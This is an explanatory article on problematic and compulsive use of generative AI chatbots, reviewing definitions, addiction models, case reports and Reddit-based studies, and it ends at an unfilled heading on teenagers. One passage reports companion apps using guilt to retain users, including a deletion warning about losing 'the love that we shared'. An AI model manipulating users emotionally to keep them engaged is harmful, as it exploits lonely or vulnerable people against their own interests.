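# Problematic use of generative AI chatbots: emotional and rational pathways to compulsive use

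## What problematic chatbot use means and where the idea comes from

Problematic use of generative AI chatbots is use that a person struggles to control and that causes distress or harms daily life. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Replika and Character.AI run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. Research on the problem is recent. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 empirical studies selected from a literature search in July 2025, of which three dated from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from 2025.

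*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s, given the pseudonym Hailey, who had generalised anxiety disorder and depression. Both were fairly well under control, and she had always coped well with study and work. In the summer of 2024 her boss suggested that staff use ChatGPT for emails to customers. Over the next two years she came to use it for about nine in ten of her professional emails. She often went through several rounds of changes, asking whether the text sounded aggressive and then, after a change, "How about now?" She also uploaded screenshots of text messages and asked whether a new partner was losing interest. While she waited to hear from graduate schools, she asked ChatGPT to predict the outcome. The predictions upset her, but she found it hard to stop asking for them.

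Hailey raised the concern herself in therapy, saying, "I'm worried I'm becoming dependent on ChatGPT." Yet in calm periods she could go days without it, and she never used it to choose gifts or plan a birthday, where she trusted her own judgement. She was distressed and had lost confidence in her own writing and decisions, but Armstrong found no significant functional impairment, meaning real damage to sleep, work, study, health or relationships. The account relies on clinical observation and Hailey's own reports, without any standardised measure, so it cannot show that ChatGPT caused the decline.

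### Reliance, attachment, dependence, addiction

Researchers use several terms for cases like this, often interchangeably. Most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed are presented as research on "dependence", but some define it as addiction, some as compulsive use and some as over-reliance. One study of "reliance" was actually about emotional bonds.

Reliance is regular use of a chatbot for a task or decision, and it may be harmless. Hailey relied on ChatGPT when she had it break up long texts to save time. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is only an expectation that the system is competent, and from over-reliance, which is delegating without checking. Emotional attachment is a bond a person feels with the chatbot, and it can be comforting without doing harm.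 Psychologists dispute whether it meets the stricter definition used in attachment theory. Compulsive use is repeated use that a person feels driven to and finds hard to stop, as Hailey did with the admissions predictions.

Dependence has the least settled meaning of these terms. Broadly, it means needing the chatbot to function or feel well. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, accepts that someone can be dependent while still in control of their use and without clear impairment. Yan uses the word only for people whose control has weakened or whose lives have suffered. The same person could therefore count as dependent under Vasiliu's definition but only as a frequent user under Yan's, so a figure for "AI dependence" means little unless the reader knows what the study measured.

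A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity rather than a substance, and gambling disorder is the standard example. Whether any chatbot use qualifies is disputed. "Problematic use" is the more cautious term, but its definition also varies. Vasiliu first defines it by distress or impairment alone and later adds loss of control to its core features. The stricter definition, which requires loss of control as well as distress or harm, is less likely to include people who are unhappy and happen to use a chatbot. Hailey meets the stricter definition through loss of control and distress.

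General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, serve many tasks, while companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer friendship, romance or role play. But people can also use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who gave ChatGPT the personality of an idol he admired. He ended up with five virtual lovers, all based on her, and spent about two hours a day with them while his sleep and work suffered.

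### What the idea inherits from gambling and gaming

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who studied slot-machine players before he turned to the internet. Griffiths (2005), in *The Biopsychosocial Approach to Addiction*, argued that all addictions, with or without a drug, share six components:

- Salience: the activity becomes the most important thing in a person's life and fills their thoughts even while they do something else. One slot-machine player missed only six or seven days of play in four or five years, most of them Christmas days.
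- Mood modification: the activity brings a buzz or a numbing sense of escape, and the person uses it to manage their feelings.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of the activity for the same effect, as when a gambler has to raise the stakes.
- Withdrawal: stopping or cutting down brings irritability, low mood or physical symptoms such as insomnia and headaches.
- Conflict: the activity damages relationships, work or study, or the person wants to cut down and cannot.
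- Relapse: after a period of control the old pattern returns, sometimes at full strength.

Griffiths calls a behaviour an addiction only if it has all six components. His rule of thumb is that a healthy enthusiasm adds to life and an addiction takes away from it. Hailey would not meet the six-part test. She used ChatGPT to steady her mood and felt conflicted about it, which fits mood modification and conflict, but it did not dominate her life, and Armstrong reports no withdrawal on the days she went without it.

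Other researchers have objected that some components, including salience and tolerance, are peripheral because they need not be negative. A keen player may think about a game all day and come to no harm. Griffiths (2019) replied in *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'* that his definitions do describe harm, and he blamed questionnaires that leave it out of their wording. He thus defends the model but concedes much of the criticism as it applies to the questionnaires, and several chatbot questionnaires borrow from the same tradition.

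Gaming is the closest precedent with official standing. DSM-5-TR, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, recognises gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the two manuals define problematic gaming differently. The American proposal has nine criteria: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, loss of other interests, continued use despite known problems, deception about the amount of play, escapism and functional loss. A player must meet five within 12 months. ICD-11 has three core features, typically over 12 months: impaired control, growing priority of gaming over other activities,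 and continuation despite negative consequences. A player can therefore meet the American threshold without loss of control, which ICD-11 treats as central.

Neither diagnostic manual lists a disorder of chatbot use. Vasiliu confirmed this in May 2026. In September, Armstrong still presented "functional dependence" as a description of Hailey's behaviour, not a diagnosis.

### Compensatory internet use

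Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, then a doctoral researcher at the London School of Economics, thought the addiction framework led researchers to overlook people's reasons for going online. In *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013), he proposed a model of compensatory internet use, in which people go online to escape trouble in their lives or relieve a low mood, sometimes with bad consequences. According to the model, they continue despite those consequences because going online relieves something worse.

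The model focuses on motives because loneliness or stress alone does not predict what a person will do online; the motive connects the distress to the behaviour. For his thesis, *Excessive internet use*, Kardefelt Winther (2014) surveyed World of Warcraft players, Facebook users and online poker players. Gaming or gambling to escape negative feelings was associated with more problems among people with low self-esteem or high stress than among those with high self-esteem or little stress. Surveys of this kind cannot establish what came first, but they give a reason to ask what a person is escaping from before counting the hours they spend online.

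On this view, a lonely person who talks to Replika every night may be coping with loneliness, well or badly. Treatment that only removed the chatbot would leave the underlying problem unaddressed.

### The I-PACE model

I-PACE stands for Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution. Its developers first published the model in 2016 to explain addictive use of particular internet applications. In *The Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution (I-PACE) model for addictive behaviors*, Brand, Wegmann and colleagues (2019) extended it to offline activities and divided the process of addiction into an early and a late stage.

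It begins with the person, whose genes, bad experiences in early childhood, depression, social anxiety and impulsivity may each raise the risk of many addictive behaviours. Other traits matter for a particular behaviour, as materialistic values do for compulsive shopping. Hailey was already anxious and had long doubted her own judgement.

A trigger then produces an affective response, such as an urge, and a cognitive one, such as closer attention to anything connected with the activity. The trigger may be something the person sees or a mood they are in. Whether the person acts depends on execution, which covers self-control and decision-making. Brand and colleagues describe a fast, impulsive system that works by learned association and a slower system for reasoning. Early on, the slower system can still restrain the impulsive one.

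If the person acts and feels pleasure or relief, they learn to expect the same next time and may adopt the activity as a general way of coping. The next trigger produces a stronger urge. After many rounds, the urge becomes craving and the behaviour becomes a habit that can feel automatic. Brand and colleagues stress that at this late stage the person is less able to resist cues tied to the activity, whatever their self-control in other matters. They also propose that compensation, or relief from bad feelings, comes to outweigh gratification.

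Armstrong finds this shift in Hailey, who began by using ChatGPT to write better emails faster and ended up using it to quiet her self-doubt. The relief reinforced her use, she trusted her own judgement less, and eventually she reached for ChatGPT without thinking. Her case gives the model some support, but a model this broad would fit many histories, and most of the brain research behind it concerns gambling and gaming. To test it properly, Armstrong suggests having patients log their chatbot use along with their thoughts and feelings at the time.

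In both the compensatory account and I-PACE, relief keeps people coming back. If a person's offline problems went away, the reason for excessive use would also disappear under the compensatory account, but a habit of the kind I-PACE describes could persist.

### What chatbots add

These ideas predate generative chatbots, which differ from games and social media feeds in ways that may matter. A chatbot answers the person directly, adapts to what they have said, and simulates understanding. Vasiliu contrasts this with gaming, where the rewards are achievement and mastery, and with social media, where approval comes unpredictably and from many people. A chatbot always replies, immediately and in private, but the content of its reply is less predictable. Some researchers hypothesize that this uncertainty works a little like a gamble, because the next answer may be the satisfying one.

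Hailey's friends and relatives would have tired of her requests for reassurance, or seen that reassurance was feeding her anxiety. ChatGPT was always available and agreeable, so nothing stopped her from asking. The psychiatrist Tamás Treuer and Adrienne Incze write in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) that simulated attentiveness and empathy may turn a tool into something closer to a relationship.

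In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) made an early call to study that change. They suggested that support can turn into dependence through a one-sided "pseudosocial" bond, the rewards of higher productivity, and the habit of handing over decisions. They saw a particular risk in ChatGPT because it has so many uses. A navigation system only helps with routes, whereas ChatGPT can draft a work report and also comfort the user about problems with their boss. The paper was a viewpoint without new data, and they acknowledged that there was not yet enough evidence to support fears of addiction.

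### The emotional and rational pathways

Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguished socio-emotional dependence, such as seeking comfort or companionship from an AI, from functional dependence, such as needing it to draft emails or translate. Later work developed this distinction into two proposed pathways to compulsive use, and Huang, Shi and Pei test both in a single statistical model.

The emotional pathway is a form of compensatory internet use that starts with an unmet need. Someone who is lonely, anxious or short of support can talk to a chatbot at any hour without feeling judged. Its warm, personal replies encourage anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts and feelings to a machine, and the person forms a bond with it. They return for comfort and may come to prefer the chatbot to people, who ask more in return. Eventually they find it hard to stay away.

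The rational pathway begins when a person judges the chatbot useful. It saves time, improves a text or settles a decision, so the person uses it again and hands over more. This transfer of mental work to a tool is called cognitive offloading. Reliance becomes a problem if the person can no longer face the task alone, or keeps consulting the chatbot after it has stopped helping. "Rational" describes only the initial judgement of usefulness, and the resulting behaviour may be unwise. The evidence for this pathway may be weaker than for the emotional one. Vasiliu cites a study of 364 users in which emotional attachment was associated with technology addiction but functional attachment was not.

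Hailey's chatbot use involved both. She started using ChatGPT for work and wanted answers from it more than company, but anxiety was a large part of why she kept using it. Even asking for a chapter summary because she was "feeling lazy" left her, over time, feeling less able to read long texts alone. Yan therefore distinguishes between what people seek from a chatbot and how well they regulate their use, so either kind of use may stay under control or become uncontrolled. Yan built this scheme from the same literature it organises, and nobody has yet tested it on independent data.

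## Telling problematic use from heavy use

Whether chatbot use is problematic depends on how it affects the person's life, whatever they use the chatbot for. Vasiliu suggests four features of problematic use: loss of control, seen in failed attempts to cut down; functional impairment; reliance on the chatbot to manage moods or cope with distress; and continued use despite known harm. Vasiliu calls this framework tentative and says it still needs empirical support.

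Emotional reliance is a doubtful requirement. A student who cannot stop handing coursework to ChatGPT may want no comfort from it, and many people who do use a chatbot for comfort come to no harm. The framework also has no check on how long the pattern has lasted or whether something else explains it better, and both matter in the wider debate about behavioural addiction. With those changes, the judgement rests on five questions:

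1. Has the person lost control of their use? Failed attempts to stop or cut down are the clearest evidence.
2. Does the use cause functional impairment or marked distress?
3. Does the person continue despite knowing about the harm?
4. Has the pattern lasted?
5. Would another condition, or a temporary demand such as a deadline, explain it better?

Use is problematic only if the answers to the first two questions are both yes. The answers to the other three show how confident to be in that judgement.

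A person's control over their chatbot use is easiest to judge from the last time they tried to stop. Assessing athletes is similarly difficult, because heavy training can look like addiction. In PsyPost's *Exercise addiction researchers warn against pathologizing healthy dedication to sports and fitness*, the researcher Demetrovics says what matters is whether the person chooses to exercise or feels compelled to. Someone who has never tried to give up a chatbot may not know whether they use it by choice or compulsion, so it helps to ask what they did when the service was down or a friend turned up unexpectedly. A person can also lose control of one kind of use but not others, as Hailey did with the admissions predictions.

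For use to count as problematic, it has to cause the distress, which can be hard to establish. Treuer and Incze describe a 30-year-old software developer who began to confide in a chatbot about her marriage. Her mood improved at first, and she saw nothing wrong. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She slept badly, spoke less to her husband, and came to believe that he was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. By then she was in a first episode of psychosis. Treuer and Incze caution that such problems may lead to chatbot use rather than result from it, since people with emerging psychosis or troubled relationships may seek out AI company.

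Her case also shows that finding another explanation, such as psychosis, is no reason to ignore the chatbot. The psychosis needed treatment in its own right and may have driven some of the chatting, so "problematic use" would not adequately describe what was wrong. Yet her treatment included less time with the chatbot, along with antipsychotic medication, better sleep and psychotherapy. Treuer and Incze advise clinicians to ask, without judgement, how long a patient has used the chatbot and what it means to them, how they sleep, whether it has taken the place of other people, and whether they have unusual beliefs about technology. A partner's account may help too, because a person who feels better for using a chatbot may not notice what they have given up.

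Duration matters because heavy involvement often passes. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026), a review covering gaming, shopping, exercise and other activities, holds that a behaviour must be stable over time to be called a disorder. It cites *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, a five-year study in which excessive behaviour was often transient. Nobody has established a minimum period for chatbots. A fortnight of late nights before a deadline is too short to count as problematic use, but if the late nights go on for months after the deadline, work no longer explains them. Severe harm, as in the software developer's case, warrants immediate help regardless of duration.

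### Why hours and frequency do not settle it

Psychologists who studied online games could easily count hours of play, but they had to decide what those hours meant. In *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, Charlton and Danforth (2007) asked 442 players questions based on addiction criteria. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together, separated the answers into two groups.

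One group covered conflict with the rest of life, withdrawal symptoms, relapse and behavioural salience (the game dominates what a person does). Charlton and Danforth call these the core criteria of addiction. The other group covered euphoria, tolerance and cognitive salience (the game is often on the player's mind). They call these peripheral criteria and take them as signs of high engagement, a strong involvement that is not pathological. Charlton and Danforth had reported a similar pattern for computing in general in *Differentiating Computer-related Addictions And High Engagement* (2004).

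Players who met the core criteria spent significantly more time on the game each week than players who met only the peripheral ones. Long hours are therefore a reason to look further, but they are not enough to identify addiction. The responses also suggested that players meet the peripheral criteria before the core ones, so for some people high engagement may be a stage on the way to addiction. A single survey cannot confirm this because it does not follow players over time.

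The distinction seems to hold for social media as well. Maurage and Billieux (2026), in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, found that core features were weakly associated with psychological and sleep problems, and peripheral features almost not at all. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (2025) rejects both criteria for social media. Charlton and Danforth had also found tolerance peripheral in gaming, but only the cognitive kind of salience.

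Someone who is learning what a chatbot can do may appear to be developing tolerance. A person who starts with emails and discovers that Claude can also fix spreadsheets and plan meals will use it more each month. They may also think about it on the train. Neither is much evidence about whether they can control their use.

Frequency has the same weakness. Vasiliu describes a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe that reported an average of 18.3 AI interactions a day under the heading of compulsive checking. A translator might reach that number in a morning of ordinary work. The checking would be compulsive if a student kept doing it after the answer had arrived, or during an exam they wanted to pass.

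Preferring a chatbot to a friend is also weak evidence of problematic use. A person may ask ChatGPT about a rash or a failed date because they would be embarrassed to ask a friend, and that is often a sensible choice. Chatbot use deserves concern when the person would rather see friends but keeps staying in with the chatbot, or when they have lost contact with friends altogether.

### Defining addiction without pathologising habits

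By the mid-2010s, researchers were describing a growing range of common activities as possible addictions, and some worried about how many more would be included. *Disordered gambling* (2014) gives the example of golfers, who spend a lot of time and money on their hobby and may feel uncomfortable after a week or two without it, though few seek treatment for it.

Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, warned that the trend could cost the whole field its credibility. Writing in the journal *Addiction*, they proposed a definition that requires serious impairment or distress, caused by the behaviour and persistent over time. They also listed four circumstances in which a behaviour should not count as an addiction:

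- An underlying disorder, such as depression, explains it better.
- The impairment results from a wilful choice, as when a top athlete accepts injuries.
- The person is going through a period of intense involvement that takes time from other things but causes no significant impairment or distress.
- The behaviour is a coping strategy.

Griffiths, whose six-component model the group had criticised, objected to all of these except the one about intense involvement. In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017), he argued that the other three would also exclude most people with drug or alcohol addictions. Many people drink to cope, many are depressed, and everyone who becomes addicted began by choice.

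The objection is strong, and the group accepted part of it. In *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0*, Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017) narrowed the coping exclusion to temporary coping that is "an expected response to common stressors or losses". Long-lasting coping that damages someone's life could now qualify as an addiction. They kept the exclusion for wilful choice because, in their view, a person who has lost control is no longer choosing, however freely they began. That exclusion is hard to apply without first establishing whether the person has lost control, so it makes sense to assess control first.

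The two sides also disagreed about tolerance and withdrawal. Griffiths argued that researchers had shown both symptoms in gambling and, to varying degrees, in gaming, and that dropping them as criteria might let more everyday activities qualify as addictions. Billieux and colleagues replied that "tolerance" in such cases may mean only a wish to do more of something, and "withdrawal" a reluctance to give it up. Charlton and Danforth's results support Billieux and colleagues on tolerance. If players usually meet that criterion before the core ones, removing it should cause few extra people to qualify. The same results support Griffiths on withdrawal, because withdrawal symptoms were among the core criteria.

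A strict definition can still include unfamiliar problems. Daydreaming is ordinary, but *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* applies the 2017 definition to it and finds that an extreme form is distinct from normal daydreaming because it impairs daily functioning and social relations. Chatbot use could also meet the definition if there is evidence that it causes this kind of impairment.

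### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that evidence for ChatGPT addiction is lacking. They note that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, especially when people adopt them quickly and daily life changes as a result. By early 2025, researchers had produced at least four questionnaires to measure ChatGPT addiction, all based on criteria for substance use disorders. Ciudad-Fernández told the Romanian newspaper Bursa, in *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025), that this was like diagnosing dance addiction with the criteria for heroin addiction.

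Their standard requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They did not find this evidence in existing research on ChatGPT and similar chatbots. According to the newspaper's account, frequent use often goes with curiosity, a wish to learn or healthy coping. If researchers call such use an addiction, people may face stigma or receive treatment they do not need, and governments may over-regulate a useful tool.

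*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which researchers used their own questionnaire and found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users. A category that includes three-quarters of users does little to identify those who need treatment.

The newspaper's headline, however, overstates the argument. The lack of robust evidence for addiction in early 2025 did not show that chatbots cannot be addictive, and the paper does not rule out that some people may come to harm. Clinicians have since described people who are hard to dismiss as enthusiasts. The man with five virtual lovers, whom Vasiliu describes, meets the requirement of impairment, but it is unclear whether the chatbot or his history of depression was mainly responsible.

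Critics of the sceptical position reply that too much caution leaves real problems undiagnosed. A person who cannot stop using a chatbot may get no help from a doctor who has read that chatbots are not addictive. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to drugs that many people take without becoming addicted but that destroy the lives of others. The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, since nobody has shown that chatbots act on people as drugs do, but it correctly implies that harmless use by the majority does not rule out serious harm to a minority. The same scoping review cites a survey of 283 people with mental health problems, some of whom reported overreliance on companion chatbots, social withdrawal and a loss of agency. The survey did not establish how common these harms are.

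Both sides can agree that a person needs help without first settling whether chatbot addiction exists. Vasiliu warns against overpathologising but also tells clinicians to watch for impairment, distress and loss of control. The amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of the judgement. Offering to talk about someone's sleep requires very little, but a diagnosis that will stay on their medical record requires far more.

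### Affection and attachment

People give chatbots names, confide in them and sometimes call them partners. Clinical psychologist Onour Impram led a 2026 review with Attila Szabo in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* on whether research shows that such bonds are attachments. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026), Impram said the team wanted to "examine what researchers had actually measured before drawing conclusions from those labels".

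In attachment theory, a stable bond serves four functions, and a toddler with a parent shows all of them:

- Closeness: the toddler wants to stay near the parent.
- Safe haven: the toddler runs to the parent when frightened.
- Secure base: with the parent nearby, the toddler feels confident enough to explore the room.
- Separation distress: the toddler cries when the parent leaves.

A chatbot could in principle serve each of these functions for an adult. The person would want it at hand and turn to it when upset. Its support would give them the confidence to do something hard elsewhere, such as phoning an estranged brother, and they would suffer if they lost access to it.

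Impram, Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten of them peer-reviewed. They separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from generative ones, because a robot seal and a Replika partner offer very different kinds of company. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. This is partly because researchers had confused attachment in the strict sense with other experiences, such as attributing feelings to a chatbot, sensing that somebody is there, or enjoying its company.

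In a survey of student Replika users, one of the 12, 90% of the students reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This support resembles a safe haven, but it does not show that Replika gave the students confidence to explore, or that they would have been distressed without the chatbot.

The review is small and is not presented as exhaustive. The detailed logs of the original search had not survived, so the reviewers checked every included study against published records. Their conclusion therefore concerns only what these studies demonstrate, and some users may well be attached in the full sense. Other researchers think the case for attachment is already stronger. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) maintains that Replika and similar applications can evoke attachment behaviours like those between people. Julian De Freitas, an associate at the HBS AI Institute,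 argues that attachment theory is the right framework for bonds with AI companions. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, take a position between these views and find that conversations with chatbots share some features with close relationships, such as mutual influence and frequent, varied talk.

Even a proven attachment would not make someone's use problematic. People are attached to their spouses, and that is usually good for them. Separation distress is also ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026) points out that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly withdraws or degrades a service that supported someone. The person may be grieving. A history of failed attempts to stop while the service was still running would suggest compulsion.

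Conversely, a person can use a chatbot compulsively without any affection for it. Someone who asks for a tenth rewrite of an email at midnight, for example, may find the chatbot tiresome.

### What healthy engagement looks like

Healthy use can be heavy or emotional. Use is healthy when the person can do something they value with the chatbot and can leave it alone when something else matters more.

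For work and study, this means adaptive delegation, in which a person hands over a task for a reason, checks the result where errors would matter, and keeps the skills they still need. A doctor who has a chatbot summarise long records, and then reads the passages on which a decision depends, saves time and still uses her own judgement. Dagnino and colleagues contrast this with habitually delegating core mental work. They cite evidence that students with AI tools solved more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well. Whether that matters depends on the task. Someone who wants a working formula for a household budget may not need to understand it, but a mathematics student is doing the exercise in order to learn the concepts. Even so, the student's use is unwise rather than problematic as long as they could stop.

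AI companionship is healthy when it adds to human contact. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people who lived alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Isolation, loneliness and depression improved among those with the robot compared with those without it. In interviews, the robot users described companionship and a restored daily routine. The study was small and tested a care robot rather than a phone chatbot, but it is evidence against treating artificial company as harmful in itself.

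The same review describes a study of a companion robot that ran on a large language model. Participants in London and Osaka valued the prospect of company but worried that the robot might replace people. Their worry was reasonable because, as *Human 2.0?* (2026) observes, AI companionship, unlike social media, involves no other human being. A person can spend an evening talking with a chatbot without speaking to another person. Asking whom the person saw or phoned this week, and whether that has changed since they began using the chatbot, can help show whether it is replacing human contact. A chatbot adds to that contact if rehearsing with it helps a shy person accept an invitation, but reduces it if they turn the invitation down so they can stay with the chatbot.

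### Three cases

The following people are invented. Their hours of use, taken alone, would rank them in the wrong order of concern.

A programmer spends six hours a day with Claude, which writes and tests code while she reviews it. She thinks about it in the shower, and her use has doubled since spring, so she would score high on cognitive salience and tolerance. But she stops work at six, and she did not miss Claude during a week's holiday. When the service went down for an afternoon, she was annoyed but wrote the code herself. She sleeps well and has friends. Her use is heavy but not problematic, because she has not lost control of it or been harmed by it. Seah and Cairns (2008) noted that programmers of an earlier generation who were called addicted still produced working programs.

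The assessment would change if she kept prompting until three in the morning with no deadline and could not stop despite having promised her partner several times that she would. Good code would not then rule out a problem. If she did have a deadline, it would be sensible to reassess a few weeks after it had passed.

A widower whose wife died eight months ago talks to a companion chatbot for an hour each night. He is fond of it, tells it about his day and says goodnight to it. He still plays cards on Thursdays and phones his daughter, and when she comes to stay he skips the chatbot without difficulty. He is often sad, but the sadness comes from his wife's death and began before he installed the app. He has not lost control of his use, which does him no apparent harm. His use also fits Billieux and colleagues' revised exclusion, because it looks like temporary coping with a common loss.

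Suppose he is still talking to the chatbot in three years. The duration would matter only if his use were a problem in some other way, because an hour of harmless conversation does not become a disorder through repetition. It would be different if he gave up cards to stay home with the chatbot, stopped answering his daughter's calls, and found that he could not miss a night even when he wanted to. His grief might also need treatment, whether or not he kept using the chatbot.

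A student uses a chatbot for two hours a day, a third as long as the programmer. He starts around midnight, means to stop after ten minutes and ends up sleeping about five hours. He has missed morning classes and failed a module. He knows his chatbot use is the cause, and he has deleted the app three times, only to reinstall it within days. This has gone on for five months, including a summer without exams. He has lost control of his use, it has harmed his sleep and studies, he continues despite knowing this, and no temporary demand explains it.

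The last step is to look for another explanation. If he lay awake until three before he started using a chatbot, insomnia may be the main problem and the chatbot a way to fill the time. Depression could also disturb his sleep and keep him from class. A clinician should check for both. If he slept normally before and sleeps normally on the few nights when the app is gone, the chatbot is the more likely cause, and "problematic use" is a fair description. This holds whether he spends the two hours talking to a fictional girlfriend or endlessly revising an essay, although the help he needs would probably differ.

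## What users who cannot stop report

People on Reddit post accounts much like the invented student's. Shen and colleagues collected such accounts from 14 Reddit forums, posted between ChatGPT's release and the end of April 2025. After searching the forums and screening the results by hand, they had 794 posts and comments. In 334 of these, people described their own addiction or feared they had one.

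Three coders first worked through samples together. Their agreement reached 0.69 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about people who discussed chatbot addiction without saying they had it. After the team excluded those people, agreement rose to 0.78, and the coders divided up the remaining entries.

Of the 334 entries, 197 described symptoms. Salience was the most common, in 109 entries, but it is weak evidence of a problem on its own. Conflict with the rest of life (63 entries) and relapse (45) are stronger evidence. One person reported that they reinstalled the app every time they deleted it, that doing anything else made their chest hurt, and that only chatting relieved the stress. If this account is accurate, they meet the strict definition of problematic use through both loss of control and distress.

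Shen and colleagues attribute the appeal of chatbots to what they call the "AI genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. Users face no practical limit on topics, characters or conversations, and can adjust every detail by typing a request. One user could not stop thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had begun. The idea explains the appeal of chatbots well, but not why only some people lose control, since the same app offers everyone the same abilities.

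### What forum posts can establish

In posts like these, many people describe failed attempts to quit, lost sleep and neglected work, often in similar terms. In early 2025, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found no convincing evidence of impaired control or harm. The posts are evidence of both, though limited, because no clinician examined the people who wrote them.

The posts cannot show how common the pattern is, because Shen and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". People who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to write such posts, and some people in serious trouble may be too ashamed to. A single collection of posts also cannot show whether AI addiction is growing, although it may be. The study's senior author, Dongwook Yoon, nonetheless calls it "a growing problem" in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*

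Posts also cannot establish cause. Someone who blames a chatbot for failing grades may be right, but a reader cannot check whether the grades were already falling or whether depression came first. The forums may also influence how people describe themselves. One user dreamed of having "relapsed" and broken a "streak" of days without a chatbot, terms people use in recovery groups.

A larger sample does not remove these limits. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to help sort 2,428 posts from two forums by theme. Difficulty with self-regulation was the most common theme, but one of the forums was r/ChatbotAddiction, where people go to discuss that difficulty.

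Actual conversations would be better evidence than people's recollections, but few are available. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines transcripts from 12 people whose chats with AI companions contained at least one sign of relational harm. Many wanted help with difficulties in their lives, and some came to trust the chatbot as a genuine companion and depend on it emotionally. The researchers picked the transcripts for signs of harm, so this sample can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs either.

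### Role play, companionship and endless questions

Shen and colleagues sorted 224 of the entries into three types according to what the person mainly did with the chatbot. Some people fitted more than one.

Escapist role play was the most common type, with 125 entries. These users became absorbed in fictional worlds they built with a chatbot, often with several characters. Their most frequent motive was interacting with an admired character or celebrity (30 entries), followed by escaping trouble or disappointment (22). One user created a perfect world where they controlled everything and no problems existed. Another spent whole days on characters and stories, and their schoolwork suffered.

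Maladaptive daydreaming came up in 22 of the role-play entries. One lifelong daydreamer found a bot modelled on a public figure they already fantasised about, and the daydreaming became far more intense. For such people the chatbot may have worsened an existing problem. Users reported that other outlets for the same interests helped most, such as writing stories, drawing, gaming or role play with other people. They called these substitutes helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them.

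In the 86 entries classed as pseudosocial companionship, users formed an emotional bond with a chatbot they treated as a friend, partner or relative. Intimacy was the main motive, though a few people wanted a free therapist, and three valued being able to say anything to a chatbot without hurting it. Loneliness was the most common background factor. These users reported trouble managing their emotions about twice as often as the role players did. One cried on realising how much time they had spent on something imaginary, but kept using the chatbot because it felt good and ended up lonely again.

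Some apps make leaving harder. When a user tried to delete a Character.AI account, a message warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described messages in which companions expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for the companions' well-being. Guilt, as well as craving, may therefore keep a person using the app. Four people with companion-type use said that spending more time with real people had helped them, whereas three role players who tried it said it had not. This contrast rests on only seven people.

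The third type, the epistemic rabbit hole, had only 13 entries. These users asked one open-ended question after another and told themselves they were being productive. They wanted information, and the chatbot supplied it faster than a web search. Of the nine who described symptoms, six reported conflict with the rest of their lives and three reported changes in their thinking, such as brain fog. None reported a relapse. One felt anxious at the thought of going back to Google. Shen and colleagues identify no remedy that worked especially well for this group.

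Thirteen posts can suggest a type, but they are too few to describe it with confidence. Hailey, who relied on ChatGPT for her emails, would not fit it well, because she wanted reassurance about the same few worries and was not very curious about new things. People like her may also be missing from the sample if they see their use as work and don't think to post about addiction.

Sexual content appeared in 23 entries. Shen and colleagues did not make it a fourth type because it was not strongly tied to any one of the three. They found little sign that users needed ever more hours for the same effect. Instead, users tended to keep more conversations open at once or use chatbots for more kinds of task. They suggest this broadening may be a form of tolerance, though it could also be ordinary learning.

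Most people who tried to recover attempted to use the chatbot less or not at all. Users rated this approach in 28 entries and called it helpful in 13 of them.

### Teenagers on Character.AI

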